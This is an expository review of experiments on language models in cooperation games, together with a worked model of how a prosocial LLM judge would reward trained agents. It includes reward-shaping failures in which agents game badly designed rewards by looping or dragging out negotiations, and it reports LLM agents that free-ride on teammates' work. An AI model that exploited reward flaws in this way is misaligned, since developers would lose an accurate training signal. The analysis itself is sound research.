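Researchers used prompts to change models' goals before reasoning models existed. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) gave GPT-3.5 one of 15 short role descriptions before a dictator game or a six-round prisoner's dilemma. There were three descriptions for each type of role: cooperative, competitive, altruistic, selfish and neutral. For example, one altruistic role was a selfless philanthropist, and one selfish role was a shrewd businessperson. None of the descriptions mentioned payoffs, so the researchers could use them unchanged in both games.

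They also varied the partner's strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, the labels and order of the options, and whether the model explained its choices. They found that GPT-3.5's behaviour matched the descriptions to some extent, particularly in the dictator game. They also found some evidence that GPT-3.5 responded to its partner's moves in the repeated game when it was given a cooperative role.

However, the prompts also gave every player in the prisoner's dilemma the goal of earning as much money as possible, and every dictator the goal of earning money for themselves. This conflicted with the philanthropist's role, although the prompt also included an instruction to make decisions consistent with that role. The neutral players were given the money goal too, so their choices do not show how GPT-3.5 plays when the prompt sets no goal.

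Phelps and Russell describe an earlier experiment by Horton that stated the goals more directly. Horton told GPT-3 models to care only about fairness, only about both players' total payoff, or only about their own payoff. Newer versions chose accordingly, but the instructions did not change the choices of older versions.

A social setting can have a similar effect even without an instructed goal. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) combined four games with five settings, including a summit between heads of state, a meeting of company bosses and a chat between friends, and ran each combination 300 times. GPT-4 always cooperated when the players were friends. In the other settings, it generally defected in the prisoner's dilemma but cooperated in games where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium that gives both players their highest payoff.

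When the players were friends, GPT-4's explanations stressed the long-term relationship, although the prompt described a single interaction. Its cooperation may therefore have come from assuming future rounds rather than from valuing the friend's points.

GPT-3.5 usually defected in this experiment, even in a game where cooperating always earned more, whereas it cooperated 65% of the time in Brookins and DeBacker's prisoner's dilemma. Early chat models were therefore not cooperative under every prompt, which makes it harder to say how much newer ones have changed.

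### Players told to maximise their own points

Tewolde and colleagues told the models, "Your objective is to maximize your total points". They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and GPT-4o. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a traveller's dilemma, and a version of the trust game in which both players move at once. The actions had neutral labels, and each model gave a probability for every action instead of picking one.

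The paper describes modern models as defecting throughout the one-shot games. All the models but GPT-4o, the oldest, did so with few exceptions. GPT-4o chose the cooperative action about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

The prompt asked for defection, at least in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, where it is the dominant choice. A model with no prosocial bias would defect, and so would a model that is generous by default but sets its generosity aside when told to. The one-shot results cannot distinguish between these two cases and show only that any prosocial bias in the newer models was too weak to override a clear instruction.

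Li and Shirado's results allow a rough estimate of how much the goal matters for GPT-4o. In both public goods games, each contributed point returns half a point to every player. GPT-4o cooperated 96% of the time with no goal and no reasoning, 33% with no goal and 15 steps of reasoning, and about 20% with an own-points goal and reasoning. By this estimate, reasoning accounts for 63 of the roughly 76 percentage points by which cooperation fell. The goal and everything else that differed between the studies, including group size, wording and the form of the answer, account for the other 13 or so. The goal might have had a much larger effect on a model that answered without reasoning.

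Some of GPT-4o's remaining cooperation probably did not come from generosity. Tewolde and colleagues report cases in which it recognised that one action was always better but still spread its probabilities across the actions to stay unpredictable.

Reasoning can't explain the newer models' behaviour in the same way. Gemini 3 Flash defected whether it reasoned first or was told to give only its answer, and the Qwen model is not a reasoning model. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers may now train all their models partly on reasoning texts written by earlier ones. If so, a model could have learned that defecting earns it more points without working this out in each game. The instruction to pursue its own points is a simpler explanation, but every condition in the study included that instruction.

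### Rules that make cooperation pay

The same players often cooperated once it was in their interest. Tewolde and colleagues added four mechanisms to the games, with the own-points goal unchanged:

- **Repetition** keeps the same players together, with an 80% chance of another round after each one.
- **Reputation** gives players new partners each round and shows them what those partners did before.
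- **Mediation** lets players hand their move to a mediator, which chooses an action according to how many players have done so.
- **Contracts** commit players to payments that depend on the actions they choose.

| Rule | Share of the possible gain from cooperation |
|---|---|
| One-shot game | 7% |
| Reputation | 23% to 32% |
| Repetition | 59% |
| Mediation | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

*Average payoffs over the four games from Tewolde and colleagues, where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates. The lower reputation figure is for players who could also see the records of their partners' earlier partners.*

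In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points a round, mutual defection earns each 1, and defecting against a cooperator earns the defector 3. Against a partner who retaliates permanently, steady cooperation earns an expected 10 points and immediate defection earns 7. The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs and by equilibrium play, so this kind of cooperation isn't evidence of a prosocial bias.

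Reputation worked worst, although in theory it can support full cooperation when players see enough of their partners' records. Players defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet.

### Free-riding that grows with experience

In *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), models can learn the consequences of free-riding through play. Five agents move around a grid and collect apples over five trials of up to 400 steps each. The map and its hidden rules stay the same across trials, and each agent keeps notes from one trial to the next. The instructions again set an individual goal, under which each agent gets credit only for the apples it eats.

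In the first of two environments, apples grow only while a shared river is clean, and cleaning takes time that an agent could spend eating. Guo and colleagues measure how evenly a team shares this work using the effective number of cleaners, which is 5 if all five agents clean equally and 1 if one agent does it all. If one agent does half the cleaning and the other four split the rest equally, the number is 3.2.

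For seven of the eight models, the effective number of cleaners tended to fall over the trials. A fall can mean that agents are free-riding or that the team has learned to specialise, so the total amount of cleaning also matters. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, and of Gemma 4 31B kept the river clean and their scores high. Teams of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash showed free-riding, as they cleaned less in later trials and earned less. One agent noted that it could rely on the others' cleaning and concentrate on harvesting.

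In the second environment, which has no river, apples regrow only if other apples still hang nearby. Every team eventually stripped the orchard. Claude Opus 5.5 preserved it longest by waiting for regrowth, but from the third trial on, its agents mostly concluded that the other agents would eat whatever they left.

Guo and colleagues also put five different models on one team. Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning and did a growing share of the work, even after noting that another agent never cleaned. DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. Claude scored far lower than it had in a team of its own copies, while the models that cleaned least gained the most. In the orchard, by contrast, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow.

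The fall in Claude's score shows only that its teammates were less helpful, not that it has a prosocial bias that survives an instruction to maximise its own score. If nobody else would have cleaned, cleaning may have been the best way for Claude to get apples for itself. Distinguishing these explanations would require replaying the same trials with Claude cleaning less and checking whether it ate more. The experiment also used only three versions of each environment.

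### Has the bias faded, or does it need an open goal?

Many early models played generously, while newer ones defect, and two explanations fit this difference. The prosocial bias may have faded, so that newer models defect by default. Or newer models may still be generous when the prompt leaves the goal open, but defect in many recent experiments because the prompt tells them to maximise their own points.

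Experiments without a stated goal give the first explanation some support. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, o1 and Gemini Flash Thinking mostly defected in Li and Shirado's one-shot dilemmas, and o1-mini mostly free-rode in the public goods games of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. But these models are no longer recent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always cooperated in Li and Shirado's dilemmas.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour best supports the second explanation. It defected when Tewolde and colleagues told it to maximise its points, but gave away an average of 41% as a dictator when Polachek and colleagues set no such goal. The comparison is weak because the dictator prompt asked for a human-like answer and most of the gifts were equal splits.

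Newer models seem to follow an instruction to maximize their own points more closely than older ones, whatever they do by default. Fontana and colleagues asked Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 to earn as many points as possible, but both cooperated with partners who ignored their moves. GPT-4o often cooperated despite a similar instruction. The newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested almost never cooperated.

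An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by giving older and newer models the same one-shot dilemmas, with neutral labels and several wordings, and varying the goal. One version of the prompt would set no goal, one would ask the model to maximize its own points, and one would ask it to maximize the total for all players. Each model would answer both directly and after reasoning, where its settings allow.

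The decisive result would be how newer models play when no goal is set. If they defect as often as they do when told to maximize their own points, the cooperative bias has faded, but if they defect only when given that goal, it remains their default. If they cooperate when answering directly but defect after reasoning, that would suggest that reasoning leads them to assume a selfish goal. Testing older models would show whether the wording can produce generous play at all, and telling newer models to maximize the joint total would show whether they cooperate when that is the task.

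Varying the payoffs would also measure how strong any remaining bias is. A player with a constant altruism weight contributes when that weight exceeds the ratio of the cost of contributing to the total benefit to others. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, this ratio is one third. If a model contributes when the ratio is 0.2 but not when it is 0.5, its altruism weight is between those two values.

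## A worked model of what a prosocial judge would reward

If a model judges by the same preferences it shows when it plays, researchers could use its altruism weight to work out which agents it would favour as a judge. The thresholds below assume that it does, and that it scores a record by putting the agent's and the partner's points into a utility formula. They are calculated from the payoffs and are not experimental findings about how judge models behave.

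The table gives the scores of three such judges for one round with the standard matrix. The first multiplies the partner's points by the altruism weight w. The second is inequality-averse, with weight α when the agent is behind and β when it is ahead. The third counts only the agent's points but subtracts a fixed penalty λ for every defection.

| Agent's move / partner's move | Points | Altruistic judge | Inequality-averse judge | Judge with a penalty |
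|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 + 3w | 3 | 3 |
| Defect / cooperate | 5, 0 | 5 | 5 − 5β | 5 − λ |
| Cooperate / defect | 0, 5 | 5w | −5α | 0 |
| Defect / defect | 1, 1 | 1 + w | 1 | 1 − λ |

### Altruism

If the partner cooperates, the altruistic judge scores cooperation higher when 3 + 3w > 5, so w has to exceed 2/3. If the partner defects, the judge scores cooperation higher when 5w > 1 + w, so w only has to exceed 1/4. The second threshold is lower because cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 point and raises the partner's by 4, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 2 points and raises the partner's by 3.

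A judge with a weight w between 1/4 and 2/3 therefore trains an agent to defect against partners who cooperate and cooperate with partners who defect, the reverse of tit-for-tat. With w at 1/2, for example, defecting against a cooperator scores 5 and cooperating scores 4.5, while cooperating with a defector scores 2.5 and defecting scores 1.5. The agent learns to cooperate with everyone only when w is above 2/3.

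These thresholds assume that the partner's moves don't depend on the agent's. Against a tit-for-tat partner in a ten-round game, the agent earns most by cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round, which gives it 32 points and the partner 27. Steady cooperation gives each of them 30. The altruistic judge prefers steady cooperation only if w exceeds 2/3. Below that weight, it ranks the same record highest as a judge that counts only the agent's points. An altruistic bias could therefore go unnoticed in training against partners who retaliate, since it would change at most the final move.

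### Inequality aversion

The inequality-averse judge also scores exploiting a cooperator below cooperating with one if β exceeds 2/5, because exploitation scores 5 − 5β and cooperation scores 3. Cooperating with a defector always scores less than defecting, because it leaves the agent with nothing and 5 points behind, for a score of zero at best, while mutual defection scores 1. With β above 2/5, this judge gives the higher score to matching the partner's move, whereas an altruistic judge with w above 2/3 gives it to cooperation whatever the partner does.

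The two judges also disagree about forgiveness. Take the scripted partner from the earlier ten-round example, which defects only in round 3.

| Agent's strategy | Total points | Altruistic judge | Inequality-averse judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 27, 32 | 27 + 32w | 27 − 5α |
| Tit-for-tat | 29, 29 | 29 + 29w | 29 |
| Permanent retaliation | 41, 11 | 41 + 11w | 41 − 30β |

The altruistic judge scores all three strategies equally when w is exactly 2/3. It ranks permanent retaliation first at lower weights and always-cooperate first at higher ones, so tit-for-tat never ranks first alone. The inequality-averse judge ranks tit-for-tat first whenever β exceeds 2/5, because a single retaliation makes the totals equal.

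That ranking depends on the judge comparing final totals. If it scores each round separately and adds up the scores, the retaliation in round 4 counts as a new 5-point gap instead of a correction of the old one. Always-cooperate then scores 27 − 5α and tit-for-tat 29 − 5α − 5β, so the judge rewards immediate forgiveness when β is above 2/5. The same preference can therefore train a forgiving agent or a retaliating one, depending on whether a developer requests a score after every round or at the end. An altruistic judge gives the same ranking both ways, since its formula only adds up points.

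The two judges differ most on costly punishment. Suppose an agent that is behind can spend 1 point to take 3 from its partner. An altruistic judge never rewards this, because both players lose points. But the gap narrows by 2 points, so an inequality-averse judge rewards it if α exceeds 1/2, as long as the agent does not end up ahead. Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* proposed the formula partly to explain why people pay to punish free-riders.

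### A penalty for each defection

A developer might reward a model with its points from the game minus a penalty λ for each move the judge objects to. Against an unconditional cooperator, defecting earns 2 points a round more than cooperating, so a model gains nothing by defecting if each defection is penalized by more than 2 points. Over ten rounds, always defecting wins 50 to 0 and always cooperating leaves both players with 30, so the penalties must total more than 20 points for cooperation to score higher.

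Against a partner who always defects, the agent gains only 1 point a round by defecting, so a penalty above 1 makes it stop. A penalty between 1 and 2 produces the same strange agent as moderate altruism, one that cooperates with this partner but still defects against a partner who always cooperates. Above 2, the agent cooperates with everyone, including partners who exploit it, because the penalty also applies to defections in self-defence. A judge that penalised only unprovoked defections would avoid this.

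If the judge instead subtracts a lump sum of 15 points from any record that contains a defection, constant defection against the unconditional cooperator still scores more than full cooperation, at 35 points to 30. A single defection scores only 32 − 15 = 17 points, so the agent learns to defect in every round or in none.

### The same judges in other games

The order of the two altruism thresholds depends on the payoffs. The next table adds a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the game that Akata and colleagues gave to GPT-4.

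| Payoffs T, R, P, S | w needed to favour cooperating with a cooperator | w needed to favour cooperating with a defector | β at which exploitation loses | λ at which exploitation loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2/5 | 2 |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 10, 8, 5, 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/5 | 2 |

In general, the first threshold is (T − R)/(R − S) and the second is (P − S)/(T − P). In Akata's game, a judge with a weight between 1/4 and 1 rewards cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors, so its verdicts look like those of an inequality-averse judge. Researchers who used only this game could easily mistake one motive for the other.

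Game theorists have studied such thresholds as properties of games. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) ask what multiple of the players' total payoff must be added to each player's own payoff before the best joint outcome becomes an equilibrium. For the standard matrix, the multiple is two. Each player then counts their own points three times and their partner's twice, which gives an altruism weight of 2/3.

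In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) ask what share of their reward players can keep, giving the rest to each other, before defection becomes attractive. In the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, players can keep three quarters. A point earned by the partner is then worth a third as much to a player as a point they earn themselves, which matches the 1/3 in the table.

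Both measures stay the same if every payoff rises by a constant or is multiplied by the same positive number. Changing the payoffs from 5, 3, 1 and 0 to 50, 30, 10 and 0 should therefore not affect the ranking given by an altruistic or inequality-averse judge. The change does matter for a judge with a fixed penalty, because a 2-point penalty no longer deters an agent that can gain 20 points.

Trained agents can show a similar threshold. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, first trained reinforcement learning agents to be selfish and then made them share more and more of their rewards. In one seven-player apple-harvesting game, the group's total reward averaged 295 when each agent had an altruism weight of 0.33, meaning it valued each other player's reward about a third as much as its own. The total rose to 540 at a weight of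 0.40, and further sharing brought no improvement. Each stage continued training from the previous one, so longer training may account for part of the jump. No language model was involved, but the result suggests that a small change in a judge's altruism weight could have a large effect on an agent or almost none, depending on how close the weight is to the threshold.

### Games with a winner and a loser

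In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a judge cannot favour both. In this model, a win gives the agent 1 point and its opponent −1, a loss does the reverse, and a draw gives each 0.

The altruistic judge scores a win at 1 − w and a loss at −1 + w. The difference is 2(1 − w), compared with 2 for a judge that ignores the opponent. This difference shrinks as w rises and reaches zero at w = 1, where the judge is indifferent to the result. When w is above 1, the judge prefers the agent to lose.

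As long as w is below 1, winning still scores highest and the best policy is unchanged, but learning it may take much longer. With w at 0.9, a win scores only 0.2 more than a loss, and if the random error in the judge's scores stays the same, the learner needs about 100 times as many games to detect the difference. Other rewards also matter more by comparison. An agent that loses 0.01 points per move would accept 200 extra moves to turn a loss into a win under a neutral judge, but only 20 under this one.

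The shrinkage depends on how the judge's preference is expressed. Apt and Schäfer note that in matching pennies, a zero-sum game, adding a share of the players' total leaves every payoff unchanged because the total is always zero. A judge that adds a share of the total would therefore be harmless in this game, although it would rank outcomes the same way as a judge that adds w times the opponent's points, with w below 1.

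Under inequality aversion, by contrast, a win scores 1 − 2β because it leaves the agent 2 points ahead, and a loss scores −1 − 2α. If β exceeds 1/2, a win scores less than a draw, which scores 0, so the agent learns to play for draws. It never learns to lose on purpose, because α is at least as large as β.

The agent's play can change well before β reaches 1/2. Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, and the agent can either accept a certain draw or take a risk that ends in a win or a loss. A win is worth 0.5 and a loss −2, so the agent should take the risk only if its chance of winning exceeds 80%. The threshold would be 50% under a judge without this bias, or under an altruistic judge with w below 1.

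### Distortions that leave the policy unchanged

A judge can give distorted scores without training a worse agent. For instance, adding a point for each round does no harm if all episodes are equally long, but it can reward the wrong behavior if the agent controls the length. Suppose a negotiating agent can close a deal worth 10 points after two rounds or one worth 8 after six. With the extra point per round, the better deal scores 12 and the worse one 14, so the agent learns to prolong the negotiation and take the worse deal.

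Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a broader class of harmless changes in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They studied reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide a learner. Besides multiplying all rewards by a positive number, a designer can safely add a bonus of the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before an action and s′ is the state after it. The potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and the discount factor γ sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. If γ is 1, the bonuses along any path add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. As long as every episode ends with the same potential, the bonuses give no path an advantage. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

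Klassen (2016) illustrates this in lecture slides with a bicycle that has to reach a goal. The bicycle loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for arriving. With a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction, a step forward and a step back earn a net point, so riding in loops forever earns more than arriving. Subtracting 3 for each step back makes the loops lose points. Randløv and Alstrøm had run into the problem in 1998, when their agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

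A judge that comments on a game during play can make the same mistake. Suppose it rates how well the two players are getting along after each round. If the agent's reward is the rating itself, every additional friendly round adds to its total. If the reward is only the change in the rating, the agent gains when relations improve and loses when they deteriorate. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws this distinction between rewarding the value of a state and rewarding an improvement in it.

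The altruistic judge's bonus in each round equals the increase in a potential Φ, defined as w times the partner's points so far. Each round's bonus therefore has the safe form, but the final potential depends on how the game was played. It is 30w after ten rounds of mutual cooperation and 0 after ten rounds of exploitation. To make the bonus harmless, the judge would have to subtract the total bonus at the end of the game.

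A bonus of the safe form still affects early learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that it has the same effect on a learner's updates as different initial estimates of each action's value. A prosocial bias of this kind would make an agent start out more cooperative, but experience could correct it. The effects of the altruism, inequality aversion and defection penalties described above persist however long the agent trains, because they change which behaviour scores best.

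### Yes/no labels and comparisons

Many judges return a label instead of a number. Suppose the judge answers "yes" when its internal score reaches a threshold. Against an unconditional cooperator, an agent that defects in k of ten rounds earns 30 + 2k points and leaves its partner with 30 − 3k. An altruistic judge with w = 0.8 scores this record at 54 − 0.4k. If the threshold is 52, the agent gets a "yes" for anything up to five defections, and the label gives it no reason to prefer fewer. Every record passes if the threshold is 45, so the labels give the agent no information.

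A yes-or-no label can also enlarge a small difference. With w at 0.7, the scores range only from 50 for constant defection to 51 for steady cooperation, but a bar of 50.5 gives the defector a "no" and the cooperator a "yes". The position of the bar may therefore matter as much as the strength of the bias.

In the zero-sum game, suppose a judge answers "yes" to any score above zero. If the judge is altruistic with w below 1, it answers "yes" to every win, because altruism shrinks the score but leaves it positive. If the judge is averse to inequality with β above 1/2, it answers "no" to wins, draws and losses.

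In pairwise comparisons, where the judge picks the better of two records, any constant it adds to both scores cancels out, but a bonus per round does not if the records differ in length. If the judge always picks the record with the higher score, its choice also doesn't show how large the difference was. A judge with w = 0.6 then makes the same choice as an unbiased one between exploiting a cooperator and cooperating with one. Its bias appears only in comparisons of records with a defecting partner, where w is above the threshold of 1/4.

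Real choices are noisier, and the noise preserves some information about the difference in scores. If the odds of picking one record over another are e raised to the difference in their scores, an unbiased judge picks the winner of the zero-sum game 88% of the time. A judge with w at 0.9 picks the winner 55% of the time.

### Predictions

Researchers could test the model by asking judges to score records that differ only in the agent's moves and the resulting points:

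- With the standard matrix, a moderately altruistic judge rewards cooperation with a defector but not with a cooperator. An inequality-averse judge never rewards cooperation with a defector.
- With the payoffs from Akata's game, the altruistic judge's pattern reverses, while the inequality-averse judge's does not.
- When a scripted partner defects once, a strongly altruistic judge ranks always-cooperate first. A strongly inequality-averse judge that looks at the totals ranks tit-for-tat first.
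- In zero-sum games, an altruistic judge prefers wins by a smaller margin than a neutral judge, and a strongly inequality-averse judge prefers draws.
- Multiplying all points by ten leaves the rankings of altruistic and inequality-averse judges unchanged, but makes a judge with a fixed penalty more tolerant of exploitation.

Predicting a particular model's verdicts from its play also requires assuming that it judges by the same preferences it plays by. There is reason to doubt this, because preferences do not always carry over even from one kind of choice to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated the preferences of Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B twice, once from 15 sets of simple choices, such as how to allocate money, and once from three social dilemmas against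 scripted partners whose rules the prompt disclosed.

Without instructions about what to value, all three models gave about equal weight to their own and the other player's payoff in the simple choices. This corresponds to an altruism weight of about 1, above both thresholds for the standard matrix. In the dilemmas, the estimated weight was close to zero. The model of judging therefore makes opposite predictions for the same language model depending on which estimate is used. Aversion to unequal payoffs was close to zero in both settings, so the predictions about altruism may be more relevant to these models.

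Preferences estimated from one dilemma helped predict choices in the others, so they were not arbitrary. They also carried over better when a persona prompt stated them explicitly. Models told to care only about themselves or only about the other player mostly did so in both settings. A judge reading a finished record is arguably closer to someone choosing between fixed allocations than to a player, because nobody is left to respond. These models might therefore judge altruistically even though they play almost selfishly.

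## Experiments in which models judge other players

Researchers can test how a model judges directly by showing it another player's move and asking for a verdict. In most of these experiments, the model assigns a label to a person who refused to help, punishes someone who split money unevenly, or decides whether a share of goods is acceptable. The verdicts vary more than one would expect from the generous play of early chat models, especially when the recipient has a bad reputation.

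### Good and bad reputations

In the donation game, a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Refusing saves the cost, but helping can earn the donor more in the long run if others are watching. Observers label the donor good or bad, and later donors can refuse to help anyone labelled bad. Game theorists call this indirect reciprocity because the return for a favour comes from third parties.

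The observers' rule for handing out labels is their social norm. Four norms are standard in this research:

| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
| Refused a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | good | good | bad | bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | bad | good | good | bad |

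The norms differ only in how they rate a donor who meets a bad recipient. Under image scoring, the recipient's reputation doesn't matter, so the donor is rated good for helping and bad for refusing. Under simple standing, the donor is rated good either way. Under stern judging, the donor is rated good only for refusing, and under shunning, the donor is rated bad either way.

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) estimated which of these norms 21 chat models follow. They used templates to generate 43,200 short descriptions of one person helping or refusing to help another. Sixteen first names, chosen to suggest two genders and four world regions, give 240 ordered pairs of donor and recipient. Each pair appears with two actions, two reputations for the recipient, nine situations (such as a request for money or food) and five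 wordings, which gives 10,800 prompts for each row of the table. The prompt presents the recipient's reputation as the model's own earlier opinion and allows only "good" or "bad" as an answer. The share of "good" answers in each row shows how close a model is to each norm.

All the models except Llama 2 7B broadly judged it good to help a good person and bad to refuse. Their judgments differed when the recipient was bad. Most rated donors as good for helping a bad person but differed on whether refusing to help was acceptable, which puts them between image scoring and simple standing. Claude 3.5 Haiku was close to image scoring. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed image scoring with shunning, and Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule.

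In most families, newer and larger models were closer to simple standing, so they were more likely to excuse a refusal. The Llama and Gemma families were exceptions. The newest models in the study are from early 2025, so the trend may not have continued.

The altruistic judge from the worked model would apply image scoring whenever its altruism weight w exceeds c/b, because it then prefers helping whoever the recipient is. If the benefit b is five times the cost c, any weight above 0.2 is enough. An inequality-averse judge would prefer refusal if both people started with the same amount, because helping leaves the donor with less than before and less than the recipient. Neither formula produces simple standing, which depends on what the recipient did in the past. Models that excuse refusals only towards bad people must be responding to more than the two payoffs.

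It is harder to say whether the verdicts show a prosocial bias. Calling someone good for helping a person of bad reputation looks lenient, but many people might do the same. Human verdicts on the same prompts would be the most useful benchmark for a judge, but Pires and colleagues compared the models with theoretical norms instead.

The verdicts also depended on details that the norms leave out, most of all the situation, but also the names. Answers were less certain for vague descriptions, such as "Liam needs help", than for specific ones, such as a person who needs money to eat. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Small gave consistent verdicts across names, situations and wordings, while Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B did not. Llama's apparent stern judging is therefore an average over answers that varied a good deal.

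Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) had already reported the same prompts, models and main results in a preprint with the same title. The preprint's abstract calls for aligning models' norms to preserve human cooperation. The journal version draws more careful conclusions, tying its claims to a theoretical model and noting that nobody has yet tested whether people would adopt a language model's norm.

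### The norm that sustains most cooperation

In that theoretical model, 100 players repeatedly play the donation game. Each player follows one of three strategies: always help, never help, or help only recipients with a good reputation (these players are called discriminators). Everyone who is not playing observes and labels the donor, using the same norm. Players tend to copy strategies that earn more and occasionally switch at random. Pires and colleagues calculated how much time the population spends in each of the 5,151 possible mixes of the three strategies, and used that to calculate how often donors help.

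With reputations that everyone shares, a benefit of five times the cost and error rates of 1%, donors helped about 96% of the time under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Most of the 21 models had norms between image scoring and simple standing, which corresponds to cooperation rates of 50% to 75%. Only Llama 3.3 70B's norm came close to the maximum.

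Image scoring does not do best, even though it is the only norm that rewards every act of help and condemns every refusal. The next table shows why by giving the share of time a player would have a good reputation in a population made up almost entirely of discriminators.

| Norm | Discriminator | Player who always helps | Player who never helps | Cooperation in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
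| Stern judging | 98% | 96% | 3% | 96% |
| Simple standing | 98% | 98% | 3% | 75% |
| Image scoring | 34% | 98% | 1% | 51% |
| Shunning | 34% | 34% | 1% | 24% |

*The last column is from Pires and colleagues. The other figures are calculated from their equations with the same error rates and shared reputations.*

Under image scoring, a discriminator who refuses to help a player with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation too. Other discriminators then refuse to help that discriminator and lose their own good reputations, so a few errors are enough to spread bad reputations through the population. A player who always helps avoids this and earns almost three times as much as a discriminator. Others copy this strategy until the population is full of players who help everyone, including those who never help. Players who never help then earn the most, and cooperation falls.

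Stern judging prevents this by protecting the reputations of discriminators and lowering those of unconditional helpers, so discriminators earn more. They also earn more under simple standing, but the advantage is only about a sixth as large, which leaves more room for unconditional helpers and the players who exploit them. Under shunning, any contact with a bad player leads to a bad label, so discriminators end up refusing most of the players they meet.

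The ranking depends on players agreeing about reputations. Pires and colleagues also studied private reputations, where players form their own opinions and do not compare them. Llama 3.3 70B's norm produced almost no cooperation in this setting, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which is close to image scoring, still produced a moderate amount. Stern judging fails here because one disagreement leads to another. Observers who think a recipient is good approve of helping them, while those who think the recipient is bad condemn it. The same equations imply that players of all three strategies would have a good reputation exactly half the time, so reputations would carry no information and players who never help would do best. Image scoring avoids the problem because it ignores the recipient's reputation.

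Small departures from a norm can also reduce cooperation. GPT-4o's norm was close to simple standing, but it produced little cooperation because the model sometimes judged a donor good for refusing to help a good recipient.

These results apply to a judge whose labels influence who receives help, as on a platform where users rate one another. An agent that instead receives the label itself as its reward would learn to help everyone under image scoring, because helping always gets the better label. A population of such agents would cooperate fully and keep helping any newcomer that never helped, as long as training continued to reward helping.

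### Verdicts under a stated goal

Pires and colleagues then added one of four instructions to the prompts and repeated the test on several models. The instructions asked the model to:

- imagine that everyone judged as it did;
- consider what it would have done in the donor's place;
- consider whether its label rewarded cooperation and discouraged refusal;
- treat maximising cooperation as its goal, since its label could influence what others do.

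Two of the prompts had fairly consistent effects. A model became less likely to call a refusal good when it was asked whether its label discouraged refusal. All the models moved towards image scoring when they were given the explicit goal of maximising cooperation.

The effects of the first two instructions varied by model. When asked to consider the donor's position, Phi-4 moved towards simple standing, which is lenient, whereas Llama 3.1 8B moved towards shunning. When asked to imagine that everyone judged as it did, Llama 3.1 8B labelled every donor bad, including those who had helped good people.

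A stated goal can change a model's verdicts without giving it the rule that best achieves the goal. When all players see the same reputations, image scoring leads to about 51% cooperation and stern judging to 96%, so moving towards image scoring is usually a mistake, though it is the right choice when reputations are private. The models appear to have treated "maximise cooperation" as "approve of cooperation", without accounting for how their labels would affect later players. A developer who wants a judge to promote a particular outcome may need to specify how to grade as well as the outcome.

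The sizes of the shifts also varied. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B changed considerably, and Qwen 2.5 7B changed little.

### Paying to punish an unfair split

Third-party punishment, which Li and Shirado also tested, lets an observer act on its verdict. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, gave this task to 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults and to four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They ran each model 1,017 times, each time giving it one participant's age, gender and psychological test scores.

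In each trial, one player divided 30 points with another, who had to accept. The divider kept between 15 and 20 points. The observer had 10 points of its own and could either accept the split or pay a set cost of between 0 and 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Each run had 60 trials, one for each combination of the six splits and ten costs.

Suppose the divider keeps 18 points and punishment costs the observer 4. If the observer accepts, the divider has 18 points, the recipient 12 and the observer 10. If the observer punishes, the divider has 0, the recipient 12 and the observer 6. Punishment does not compensate the recipient, and the three players together lose 22 points.

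All four models punished more often than people. The odds of o3-mini punishing were 11.7 times the human odds, and the ratio was 34.8 for GPT-3.5 and 44.9 for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished in 30% of trials, these ratios would mean that the models punished in about 83%, 94% and 95%. The ratio printed for DeepSeek-V3, 8.4, is probably an error, because the regression coefficient next to it implies a far larger number.

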